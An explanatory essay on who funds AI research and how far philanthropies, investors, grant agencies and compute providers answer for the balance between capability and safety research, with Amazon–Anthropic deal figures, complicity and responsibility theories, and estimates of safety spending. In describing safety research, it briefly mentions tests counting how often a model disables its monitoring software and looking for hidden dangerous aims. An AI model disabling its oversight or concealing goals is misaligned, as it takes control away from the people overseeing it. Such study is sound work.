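# What funders and compute providers owe for the direction of AI research

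## Who pays for AI research and what each can control

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) takes skilled people, data and compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train, study and run AI models. Compute is often the biggest expense for labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) put the compute bill of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

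Four kinds of funder supply much of the money and compute for AI research: philanthropies, investors, government grant agencies and compute providers (companies that rent or supply large amounts of compute to AI developers). They influence the research agenda, meaning the overall mix of questions that AI researchers work on, including the balance between making AI more capable and making it safe. A foundation trustee approving a grant, a pension fund that owns shares in a lab and a parliamentary committee checking whether an agency spent public money well all need to know how far each funder is answerable for that balance and what it can do about it. To find out, they have to assign responsibility, measure where the money goes now and estimate how much funding changes research. They can then choose what conditions to attach to money or compute, and work out how to check and enforce them.

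### Capability research and safety research

Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. One example is looking for a training method that yields a better model from the same compute. Another is building agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, and trying to get them to complete a full day's programming work instead of an hour's.

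Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. In one branch, interpretability, researchers trace a model's answers back to the internal computations that produced them, partly in the hope of finding a dangerous aim that the answers do not reveal. In another, researchers set up tests in which a model has the chance to disable the software that monitors it, and count how often it does.

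Some research improves both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer then trains the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. This makes the first model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and also much better at following ordinary instructions, which is most of what a paying customer wants. The result was a large spillover, which is a gain in capability from work done for safety, or the reverse.

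Both definitions depend on the purpose of the research. That suits a funder, who has to judge a proposal before there are any results, but purpose is easy to claim, and a result can serve ends the researcher never intended. "Serious harm" is also open to interpretation. One funder counts a chatbot's offensive replies and another counts only disasters, so a total for safety spending means little unless whoever produced it explains which definition they used.

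### The four kinds of funder

A philanthropy gives money that the recipient doesn't have to repay. A prominent example in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In return, a philanthropy wants some change in the world, and perhaps credit for it. It answers to its trustees, often to one donor family, and to the regulators who enforce charity law, but not to voters or customers. It exercises control through the grant agreement, which sets out the work, the payment dates and the reports the recipient owes.

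Investors provide capital and want it to grow. A venture capital firm answers to the pension funds, endowments and wealthy families whose money it manages, and a listed company that invests answers to its own shareholders. The sums are far larger than those in most grant-making. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, counted $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, of which $188 billion went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving company Waymo. The public can now invest too. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors can influence a company through any votes their shares carry and sometimes through a seat on the board. But a large investment may bring few votes. According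 to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of share that has almost no vote.

A compute provider supplies chips, data centres and the electricity and staff to run them. It wants payment, preferably promised years ahead. It may also want a demanding customer to learn from. Amazon, one of the largest providers, describes its chip engineers and Anthropic's as in contact almost daily over the design of the next generation of chips. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, were running at $184 billion a year. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that the company expected $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, largely on AI data centres. Such a company answers to its shareholders and to the governments that regulate its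 trade. Its service contract with a customer fixes price, quantity and delivery, and can also limit what the customer may do with the machines.

It is debatable whether a provider owes the public anything beyond that contract. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a policy paper, argues that it does, both legally and ethically. The paper gives providers four jobs: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. All four concern compliance with existing government rules, so a provider could do them all well without having a view on how much of its customer's research is about safety.

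Government grant agencies, such as the US National Science Foundation, spend public money, mostly in universities. They want knowledge that others can use, trained researchers, and progress on the legislature's goals, and they answer to ministers, legislators and public auditors. Their typical tool is the funding notice, a public call that gives the topic, who can apply and the criteria for choosing among applicants. A notice influences research unusually early, because researchers who want the money shape their proposals around it before anyone has signed an award.

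Customers also pay for much of a successful lab's research, but they can influence its direction only by buying or not buying. Forlini reported that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the same quarter in which it spent $5.6 billion on compute. The faster those sales grow, the less the lab needs any particular funder.

### Five billion dollars, from Amazon to Anthropic and back

One company often holds several of the four roles. A company that invests in an AI developer and also does business with it, as Amazon does, is usually called a strategic investor.

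In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Amazon was investing $5 billion in the company, on top of $8 billion in earlier years, and might invest up to $20 billion more. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. Anthropic's later prospectus set the minimum at $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

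The $5 billion bought Amazon preferred shares without votes. Anthropic pooled it with money from other investors and from customers. Anthropic pays AWS for computing capacity and owes the minimum whether or not it uses that capacity, although it pays only as the capacity arrives (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The minimum averages $11 billion a year, so $5 billion would cover five to six months. AWS records the payments as sales, and Amazon builds more data centres. More of Amazon's investment becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of capacity, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. By the end of June, Amazon had put in a second $5 billion, and $15 billion remained.

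The Decoder noted that such deals are circular and work in the long run only if AI revenue keeps pace with the spending. Amazon is funding only part of what Anthropic will pay it. All $25 billion of the April agreement would cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic owes AWS, and the rest has to come from customers and other investors.

Funding in kind gives the funder firm control over where the money goes, but none over which questions the researchers then study. Quartz (2026) reported that part of Amazon's $50 billion commitment to OpenAI took the form of cloud services rather than cash. Broadcom, which leases chip equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the loan can only cover rent on that equipment and can never reach Anthropic as cash.

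Amazon is both a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its compute suppliers, so it gains when Anthropic's value rises and when Anthropic needs more compute. It also earns fees when customers buy from Anthropic through its cloud marketplace, because Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee on such sales (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported. More capable models help Amazon in all three roles. But Amazon is also a rival that sells its own models, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its suppliers might put their own need for compute first.

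Amazon still has a financial interest in safety. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. A grave accident could wipe out much of that value. But this interest covers only harms that would reduce Anthropic's value, not all harms.

Amazon described the conditions on its later $20 billion for Anthropic as "certain commercial milestones". Google has a similar arrangement and can withhold part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The companies redacted the targets and much else in the contracts they filed, so an outsider cannot rule out a clause about safety, but the public evidence shows only conditions about chips and sales.

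It is also hard to say what the money pays for. The April agreement is a single commitment that covers both training Claude and running it for customers, and only the training is research in the ordinary sense. Anthropic manages compute from all its suppliers as one interchangeable pool, so a supplier's chips are as hard to trace to a particular use as its money. Finding out how much of Amazon's $5 billion went to safety research would require asking Anthropic how it divides the pool.

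Two charities also hold shares in Anthropic. They have irrevocably given their votes to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so they have money at stake but cannot vote.

### When each funder can act

Each instrument works at some moments better than at others.

| Funder | Before funding | At signing | During the work | By withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Chooses fields, invites or rejects proposals | Writes purpose, conditions and reporting duties into the grant agreement | Reads reports, releases instalments | Stops instalments where the agreement allows, or declines to renew |
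| Investor | Examines the company, declines to invest | Negotiates price, votes, board seats and the conditions for later payments | Votes, questions managers, holds back a payment if the company misses a condition | Refuses the next round, or sells its shares |
| Compute provider | Checks who the customer is, decides who gets scarce capacity | Sets quantity, price, permitted uses and grounds for ending the contract | Delivers capacity, enforces the permitted uses | Suspends or ends service where the contract allows, or declines to renew |
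| Government agency | Publishes a funding notice, has experts review proposals | Sets the terms of the award | Reviews progress, audits spending | Suspends or ends the award under its legal procedures, or drops the topic from later notices |

Before signing, a funder can refuse for almost any reason and loses only the deal. Afterwards, it has few rights beyond those it negotiated. A safety condition is a requirement about safety that a recipient must meet to get or keep money or compute. It would need a stated test in the contract and a payment that depends on passing it. Large AI contracts already include both, as the staged payments in the Amazon and Google agreements show, but it is hard to write a safety test that is as easy to check as a delivery of chips.

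Withdrawal is often an investor's weakest threat. Selling shares in a lab to another investor takes no money out of the lab. Refusing to join the next funding round does deprive the lab of money, unless someone else provides it. A funder's replaceability is the degree to which another funder would supply the same money or compute. It must be high for most investors in a market that raised $300 billion in three months. A small university group with only one grant is far more vulnerable to a funder's withdrawal.

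Compute providers fall somewhere in between, and how much they can control depends largely on the contract. By Zinner's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic can leave its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. Either side can cancel Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027. By then, Anthropic should be paying about $3.1 billion a month for the capacity. Few companies could replace that much compute in 90 days, so SpaceX will have a power over Anthropic's work that hardly any shareholder has. If SpaceX used that power, it would lose about $3.1 billion a month in sales.

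## Working out who is answerable

A funder may be able to stop a project and still not be answerable for what comes of it. Philosophers recognise several grounds for holding one party responsible for what another does. The first party may have caused part of a harm, been complicit in a wrong, taken part in a system that produces bad outcomes, or held a role that carries duties. These theories come from debates about public officials, humanitarian aid, clothing factories and medical research. Their authors did not apply them to AI funders, so all the conclusions drawn from them about the invented lab below are extrapolations, and some are open to dispute.

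### One lab, four funders

Suppose a young lab builds an agent that finds and exploits weaknesses in software, for companies that want to test their own defences. Four funders support it:

- A foundation gives $10 million for interpretability research on the agent.
- A venture fund invests $200 million and takes a seat on the board.
- A cloud company supplies $600 million of compute, under a contract that lets it ask for the results of safety tests.
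- A government agency grants $5 million for a study of how agents plan long tasks. The study ends a year before the agent's release.

Shortly before the release, the lab's testers warn that criminals could easily use the agent to attack hospitals. The fund's director reads the warning in the board papers and votes to go ahead because a rival is about to release a similar agent. The foundation's staff hear of the warning from the researchers they support and urge the lab to wait. The cloud company never asks for the test results, and the agency does not know about them. The lab releases the agent, criminals use it to shut down several hospitals, and patients die.

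The criminals and the lab are plainly to blame. Both are easy to identify under ordinary legal reasoning, which assigns responsibility to those whose voluntary and informed acts caused the harm. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, calls this the liability model. It is harder to apply to the funders, each of whom supplied only part of what the lab needed.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any one of them. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the organisation as a whole, lets too many people off. Thompson instead held officials responsible as far as their own acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, unless they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. By that standard the fund's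 director is personally responsible for the vote, even though the board decided jointly.

Pierson and Millum (2018), in *Health Research Priority Setting*, make a similar argument about people who work for funders of medical research. No programme officer can decide alone what an agency supports, but each should use whatever leeway the job allows to bring the organisation closer to meeting its duties. Pierson and Millum accept that an executive may not be obliged to redirect a company's money if doing so would mean dismissal.

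### Complicity in another's wrong

In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. People whose involvement has no causal effect, such as those who pardon a wrong wholly in the past, are not complicit. In a bank robbery, the getaway driver is a co-principal, while a teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame.

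*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their 2013 book, gives a formula for how much blame a complicit person deserves:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people acted voluntarily, knew that they were contributing and knew that the act was wrong. Badness is how bad the main wrong was. Contribution depends on how central the help was, how close it was to the harm in the chain of causes, and whether the helper could have reversed it, among other things. Shared purpose is the extent to which the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. Because the teller did not act voluntarily, the teller's responsibility is zero, which makes the blame zero too.

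Nobody could put real numbers into this formula, but its structure shows that a funder can deserve blame without sharing a lab's aims, because the first half can be positive when shared purpose is zero.

In the example, the wrong is releasing the agent despite the warning. On most views, building a capable agent was not wrong in itself, so no one can be complicit in it. Of the four funders, the venture fund deserves the most blame, because it knew about the danger and acted freely, and its director's vote arguably made it a co-principal in the decision to release.

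The cloud company contributed far more than the fund and could have reversed its contribution by suspending service. It did not know about the warning, but what a contributor should have known also counts. The company was hosting software built to break into other software and had a right to see the test results, so it should probably have asked for them.

The foundation did know, but it paid for work that helped the lab understand the agent, and it argued against the release. The foundation is hard to blame for anything, unless it let the lab use its name to reassure customers. The agency didn't know and had no reason to suspect.

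Some philosophers think that complicity doesn't require a causal contribution. Lawson (2013) argues in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* that people are blameworthy for a collective harm if they knowingly take part in it, whether or not their part has any effect. Lawson starts from the work of Christopher Kutz, who, according to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, treats complicity as a responsibility on top of what a person owes for harm done directly. On Lawson's view, an investor with a tiny stake that knew about the warning and put in more money anyway could share the blame, whereas Lepora and Goodin would first have to show how the money might have contributed to the harm.

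### "Someone else would pay"

The venture fund can argue in its defence that if it had refused, another investor would have supplied the same $200 million and the hospitals would have closed anyway.

A simple calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose that, when the funders signed, a careful assessor would have put the chance of such an attack at 2% and the damage at $5 billion. The expected harm of the project was then 2% × $5 billion, or $100 million. If *r* is the chance that another funder would have supplied the same support, refusing would have lowered the expected harm by:

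(1 − *r*) × $100 million

Venture capital is plentiful, so *r* might be 95% for the fund, in which case its refusal would have prevented only $5 million of expected harm. Compute on this scale is scarcer, so *r* might be 40% for the cloud company, and its refusal would then have prevented $60 million. These values are guesses. Economists have some evidence on how far funding redirects research, but nobody knows *r* for a particular deal.

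For the foundation, replaceability matters in the opposite direction. A grant that cut the chance of an attack from 2.5% to 2% prevented $25 million of expected harm if nobody else would have paid for the work. With *r* at 20%, it prevented $20 million. So a foundation does the most good with its money by funding useful safety research that other funders neglect.

The calculation also assumes that the replacement would behave like the original funder. Suppose the next investor would have pushed for an even faster release, raising the chance of an attack to 3%. The expected harm after the fund's refusal would then have been 95% × 3% × $5 billion, or $142.5 million, which is $42.5 million more than if the fund had invested. But if the fund had invested on condition that outsiders test the agent first, and the tests had halved the chance of an attack to 1%, the expected harm would have fallen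 to $50 million.

On these figures, investing with a condition is the best choice and refusing is the worst. But a lab with other investors waiting can turn the condition down. The 95% figure is a reason to excuse the fund, but it is also why the fund lacks bargaining power unless the other investors insist on the same condition.

Replaceability is not a reliable way to divide the blame either. Suppose four investors each supplied part of the money. If each was 95% replaceable, each could have prevented $5 million of expected harm by refusing. Together, that accounts for $20 million of the $100 million and leaves $80 million attributed to nobody. If the lab needed all four and could replace none of them, each refusal would have prevented the full $100 million, and the total would be $400 million. An investor that discounts its share of the harm in this way must also discount its share of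 the good. If the agent helps other hospitals repair their software, a 95% replaceable investor can take very little credit.

A fund is still complicit if other investors would have replaced its money, because complicity doesn't depend only on the difference that a funder made. Lepora and Goodin distinguish an essential contribution, without which the wrong would not have happened in any similar situation, from a potentially essential one, which is necessary on some paths to the wrong but not on others. A back-up assassin makes a potentially essential contribution even if the first assassin succeeds, because the first might have missed. The fund's money was necessary on every path where other investors stayed out. Replaceability therefore reduces the fund's contribution, but not to zero. The other factors in its complicity don't change, because the fund still knew about the warning and wanted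 an early release.

A complicit funder may have made the right choice. Lepora and Goodin accept that supplying a warlord can be a lesser evil than letting people starve, but they still count it as an evil. A fund that stayed to press for better tests might also have chosen the lesser evil, but the director who voted for the release did not.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a more practical test. They set a standard of conduct separate from legal liability. Under this standard, a company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in a harm to someone's human rights.

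| Finding | Meaning | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | Its acts or omissions make it more likely that someone else will do the harm | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce the harm that remains, and help to provide a remedy |
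| It is directly linked to the harm | A business relationship connects its products or services to the harm, but it has not contributed | Use its influence, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. It doesn't have to provide a remedy itself |

Most arguments about funders concern the line between contributing to harm and being linked to it. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, explained in 2017 how to draw this line for banks. A bank that finances a building project with a clear risk of forcing people from their homes may contribute to the evictions if it knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing to make its client prevent them. A bank that took reasonable steps would normally only be linked to the evictions. But if it learns of continuing harm and does nothing for a long time, it may move from being linked to contributing.

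The best answer to funders who plead uncertainty is to judge them as OHCHR judges banks, by what they did or failed to do given what they could have known, and not by whether harm followed. Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, turned out to serve capability as well as safety. But Pierson and Millum reply that uncertainty isn't complete ignorance, since research on diabetes is much more likely to help people with diabetes than people with HIV. In harder cases, OHCHR's standard means that a funder that checked properly is not at fault for harm it couldn't have foreseen, but one that never checked cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

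In early 2017 a group of large banks, including Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, tried to narrow the test by claiming that a bank generally contributes to harm only through its own activities, such as how it treats its staff. Ruggie, who had produced the Principles, rejected this in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper* (2017). He gave the example of a general loan to a private prison company facing allegations of severe abuse. He argued that a bank that makes such a loan without a thorough investigation and strict conditions contributes to any abuse that follows, even though the loan is not for a particular prison.

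Much of the support for AI labs is equally general. Labs can spend the money they raise from shares on whatever they choose, and Anthropic manages its compute as one pool. If Ruggie is right, an investor isn't exempt from the test just because nobody can trace its money to the dangerous project.

By this test, the venture fund in the example contributed to the hospital closures. The cloud company probably did too, because the risk was obvious and it never used its right to ask for the results. If it had asked for them and pressed the lab to delay, it would only have been linked to the harm.

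The foundation may not be linked to the harm, because OHCHR looks for a connection between the harm and the finance itself, and the grant paid for something else. The part of the Principles that contains the test also covers businesses, so a foundation that only made grants would be adopting the test by choice. The agency would come under the separate duty of states to protect people from abuses by companies.

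The lab, the fund and the cloud company would all have to contribute to a remedy, such as compensation for the patients' families. OHCHR gives no formula for their shares, but it puts the main duty on whoever was most directly involved, here the lab. It also warns against making the one willing contributor pay for everything, because that would give the others a reason to deny responsibility. If the three could not agree on their shares, a mediator or a court would have to decide.

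The cloud company would also have to decide whether to keep the lab as a customer. Ruggie (2016) wrote in a letter that a company must be willing to end a relationship, particularly when abuses are severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time. A contract may forbid this, so OHCHR suggests including a right to leave if the client fails to deal with risks to human rights. A company that stays must be able to show it is still trying to reduce the harm, and must accept the consequences, including any legal ones.

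### Responsibility for the balance itself

Complicity requires a particular wrong, and the UN test requires a particular harm, but a research agenda with too little safety research is neither. Each lab may be acting lawfully and cutting a few weeks of testing because its rivals have done the same, and nobody has chosen the combined result.

Young developed a theory for situations like this, using the clothing industry as her main example. Workers as young as 13 or 14 sew clothes for 10 to 16 hours a day in factories that retailers in rich countries rarely own or run. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The factory owners say that competitors would undercut them if they treated workers better. Big brands put pressure on exporters, who put pressure on the owners. Some owners break the law and deserve blame, but punishing them leaves the pressure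 in place. Young observed that when one factory shuts, two more are likely to open somewhere else.

Young concluded that everyone whose actions contribute to such a system shares responsibility for changing it. Her "social connection model" doesn't isolate culprits, and it counts normal business practice as part of the problem. It focuses more on reform than on past blame, and people can meet the responsibility only by acting together. Under the liability model, replaceability ("someone else would pay") is an excuse, but Young saw it as a reason for buyers to organise, because one buyer's refusal changes so little.

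Funders and compute providers do not all owe the same. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004), a report of a talk by Young, describes four considerations that help people decide how much responsibility to take on. Power is the capacity to change the system. Privilege is a favoured position in the system, which often brings power. Interest is a stake in changing the system, which victims also have. Collective ability is access to groups that can organise others. The table applies these considerations to the four funders.

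| Funder | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Little over the lab, more over what safety researchers study | Earns nothing from the lab | Strong, if its mission is to reduce harm from AI | Can bring researchers and other philanthropies together |
| Venture fund | One vote on the board | Profits as the lab grows | Weak, unless an accident would wipe out its stake | Knows the other investors in each funding round |
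| Cloud company | Can limit or suspend compute | Earns money whenever the lab uses its machines | Mixed, because safety work may slow sales | Has few rivals, but competition law restricts what they can agree |
| Grant agency | Little over the lab, more over universities | Makes no profit | Strong, because it answers to the public at risk | Works with universities and other agencies |

The cloud company has the most power over the lab, and the foundation and the agency have the clearest reasons to use the power they have. None of them can do much alone, as one would expect from Young's theory.

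The theory may not apply to AI. Young wrote about structural injustice, in which a system threatens large groups of people with domination or deprivation while it gives others power or abundance. Someone who thinks the race for capability endangers the public and enriches a few investors could call it a structural injustice, but someone who expects faster progress to benefit almost everyone would not.

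Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, objects to Young's view that only people who take part in an unjust system have a responsibility to help change it. Gunnemyr imagines a group that could greatly reduce child prostitution but has no part in it and makes no money from it. Surely the group ought to act. Gunnemyr suggests that responsibility rests on other facts, such as causing an injustice to continue, benefiting from it or being able to put it right. Taking part does give a person some responsibility, but an excuse or a stronger duty can override it.

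The disagreement between Young and Gunnemyr matters most for philanthropies. On Young's view, a rich foundation can avoid all responsibility for AI by never funding it, whereas on Gunnemyr's, its ability to help is already a reason to help. Gunnemyr's view is more convincing here, since it would be odd if funding interpretability research gave a foundation a responsibility that it could have avoided by ignoring the problem.

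### Duties that come with a role

What funders owe also depends on what kind of organisation they are. Pierson and Millum describe three kinds of duty that funders of medical research can have. Every funder has general duties of justice and beneficence. These favour research with the highest social value, meaning the greatest expected benefit, with extra weight given to benefits for people who are badly off. Constitutive duties come from the type of organisation a funder is. Acquired duties come from what a particular funder has done, such as making a promise or harming someone.

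Governments have the least freedom to fund whatever research they like, because their money comes from taxes. Pierson and Millum argue that an agency should support the research with the most social value, and should also help people whom the state has harmed. In Flint, Michigan, the state supplied families with water that contained lead. If the rest of the government failed to compensate them properly, its health department should have given priority to research that might help the affected children. Similarly, if the agency in the example had itself funded the hacking agent and ignored its reviewers' warnings, it might have owed the hospitals research on how to protect them.

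A charity must also seek social value, partly because it pays less tax, but only within its mission. The American Heart Association, for example, has a strong duty to fund the best research on heart disease and strokes, but no special duty to fund equally valuable research on something else. So a foundation that exists to reduce risks from AI should look for the most valuable safety research and be able to explain its choices to its donors.

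This argument applies only partly to AI. Pierson and Millum allow private funders less discretion than usual because health research affects human rights, including the right to health care. A similar argument applies to research that stops an AI agent from closing hospitals, but not to research that makes a chatbot more polite.

The managers of the venture fund might say that none of this concerns them, because they have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose money they manage, and those people want profits. Pierson and Millum answer with an argument from the philosopher Joseph Heath. The owner of a petrol station can cut prices without worrying about the station across the road, because competition makes markets efficient and society gains from that. Companies have a duty to make profits for their shareholders for the same reason. But that reason doesn't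 apply when the profit comes from a market failure, and then a company's duties to society come first. Hospital closures are a standard example, because most of the harm falls on people who have no dealings with the lab.

This seems ethically right, but it doesn't change the law. Managers who gave up returns for the public's sake without their clients' consent could be taken to court. They can avoid this by agreeing on terms before they take anyone's money. The fund's founding agreement can rule out some investments or require safety tests before others, and investors who dislike the terms can go elsewhere. The managers' fiduciary duty then requires them to follow these precautions.

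Some clients would also gain financially. A pension fund that owns shares in hospitals, insurers and software companies could lose more from one large attack than it would ever make from the lab.

The cloud company has shareholders too, and can make the same defence with the same limits.

### Who should choose the questions

A duty to fund the most valuable research is hard to carry out when people disagree about what is valuable. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. Science is "well-ordered" if it pursues the questions that representatives of all the outlooks in a society would choose together. They would first learn from experts what each line of research might achieve, and from one another what each of them needs. An opinion poll would fail this standard because most respondents would know too little, and leaving the choice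 to scientists would fail it too.

Nobody could hold Kitcher's discussion, but a funder can approximate it more or less closely. The foundation could put its proposals to a panel that included nurses and patients as well as engineers. A venture fund that chooses labs by expected profit would match the ideal agenda only by luck.

Many researchers would object to both. They value the freedom to choose their own questions, and with good practical reason, because they usually know better than a funder which problems are ready to be solved. But a freedom that protects them from punishment for asking a question doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the answer, and every funder with more applicants than money already chooses among questions. Kitcher thought that even the freedom to inquire can give way when research is likely to make life worse for people who are already disadvantaged, but doubted that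 official bans would help.

The objection is stronger when a funder tries to control the results, for example by suppressing a finding that embarrasses it, or when researchers have nowhere else to go. A researcher turned down by a small foundation can apply elsewhere, but a refusal from the only company with enough chips may make the project impossible, much as a ban would.

That leads some people to conclude that only governments should decide, since voters can remove them. Pierson and Millum would largely agree about companies in an ideal world, where companies could pursue profit while governments corrected the market and shared its benefits fairly. But they argue that others may have to step in when governments fail to do that. The UN Principles are firmer, since they make companies responsible for respecting human rights whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and this responsibility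 goes beyond obeying national law.

These replies justify a funder in refusing to contribute to serious harm, but they give it much less justification for deciding what a whole field should study. If the cloud company had refused to host the hacking agent until the lab dealt with its testers' warning, it would only have been declining to take part in a harm. But if it gave compute only to research its executives liked, even if that was safety research, it would be privately setting priorities for the public.

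## Measuring how much money and compute goes to safety

Anyone judging whether a funder has done enough about the balance between capability and safety needs to know what share of the total goes to safety. People have tried to calculate this share for money, staff, papers and compute. Their results can differ by a factor of twenty or more, mostly because they chose to count different things.

### Money

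Measuring the share of AI spending that goes to safety requires a list of funders and a decision about which of their grants count as safety research. The share is the total of those grants for one year, minus any money that one funder passed to another, divided by total AI spending in the same year. Philanthropy is the easiest place to start, because several foundations publish their grants.

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone.

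| Philanthropy | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June | Reducing risks from AI, mostly with other donors' money |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $30–40 million | $20–40 million planned | Mostly extreme risks from AI |
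| OpenAI Foundation | $41 million | $1 billion committed in eight months | All its causes |

Adding the funders' totals together would count some money twice. Longview mainly advises other donors, so its total may include money that those donors also report. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so that money appears in both funders' totals.

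The amount a funder commits also differs from what it spends in a year. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Spread evenly, that is about $58 million a year for the first two years, but a database that records grants when the funder approves them would show about $138 million in the first year and nothing afterwards. It is also unclear whether the Epoch grant should count as safety spending, because Epoch's data help both people who worry about AI and investors deciding which lab to back.

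The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could change the totals more than any other philanthropy. It gave about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Counting all of that as safety funding would roughly double the philanthropic total for the year, even though only one of the foundation's three programmes, AI Resilience, comes close to safety research. That programme covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. The other two aim to cure diseases and help communities benefit from AI, and one of the foundation's recent projects is AI forecasting for small farmers.

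### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

Some people who track the field concluded in 2026 that government money for AI safety had overtaken philanthropy around 2023. The main programmes are easy to list:

- The United Kingdom announced £100 million (about $125 million) in April 2023 for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Its recorded funding had reached about $159 million by mid-2026.
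- ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, set aside about $74 million for a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.
- Canada promised about $36.5 million over five years for its own safety institute.
- Australia promised about $19.7 million.
- The US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

The European Union also belongs on the list, but its research programmes pay for "trustworthy" AI alongside AI in general, so separating the two would mean reading the individual grants.

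In 2023 the largest philanthropic funders gave about $80 million: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, around $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Britain alone announced more than that, but a government doesn't spend £100 million in the year it announces it. If the British money were spread over just two years, it would come to about $62 million a year. Adding the NSF's $10 million would bring the government total to about $72 million, still less than the philanthropic total. Some of the British money was also not for safety research, since the taskforce was meant to build up Britain's own capability in large models as well.

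For later years the claim is wrong by a wide margin. The five programmes total about $309 million over roughly three and a half years, or $88 million a year. Coefficient Giving committed four times as much in 2025. These totals may leave out some running costs, but the omissions would have to be very large to reverse the result. Governments did announce more funding than philanthropies for a while.

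### Investment in AI as a whole

Estimates of safety's share of AI funding usually use private investment as the denominator. S&P Global (2026) counted $217.7 billion raised by generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, about twice the total for all of 2025, which implies roughly $109 billion for 2025.

Totals like this depend on who counts as an AI company. As the first section reported, four companies raised $188 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second. Those five deals come to $253 billion, $35 billion more than S&P Global's total for the whole industry over the same six months. One of the four, Waymo, makes self-driving cars, which must explain part of the gap, but it raised too little to explain all of it.

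Investment totals also leave out a lot of money. Our World in Data warns that its series on private investment in AI excludes debt, grants, government funding, listed companies and companies' own research budgets. The series would not include Amazon's $220 billion of capital spending for 2026.

Not all investment goes to capability research. When it raised the $65 billion, Anthropic (2026) said the money would advance its safety and interpretability research, add compute to meet customer demand, and expand its products. Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell safety tools and services. Comparing philanthropic grants with venture capital as "safety versus capability" therefore counts some safety research as capability spending, along with a lot of spending that isn't research.

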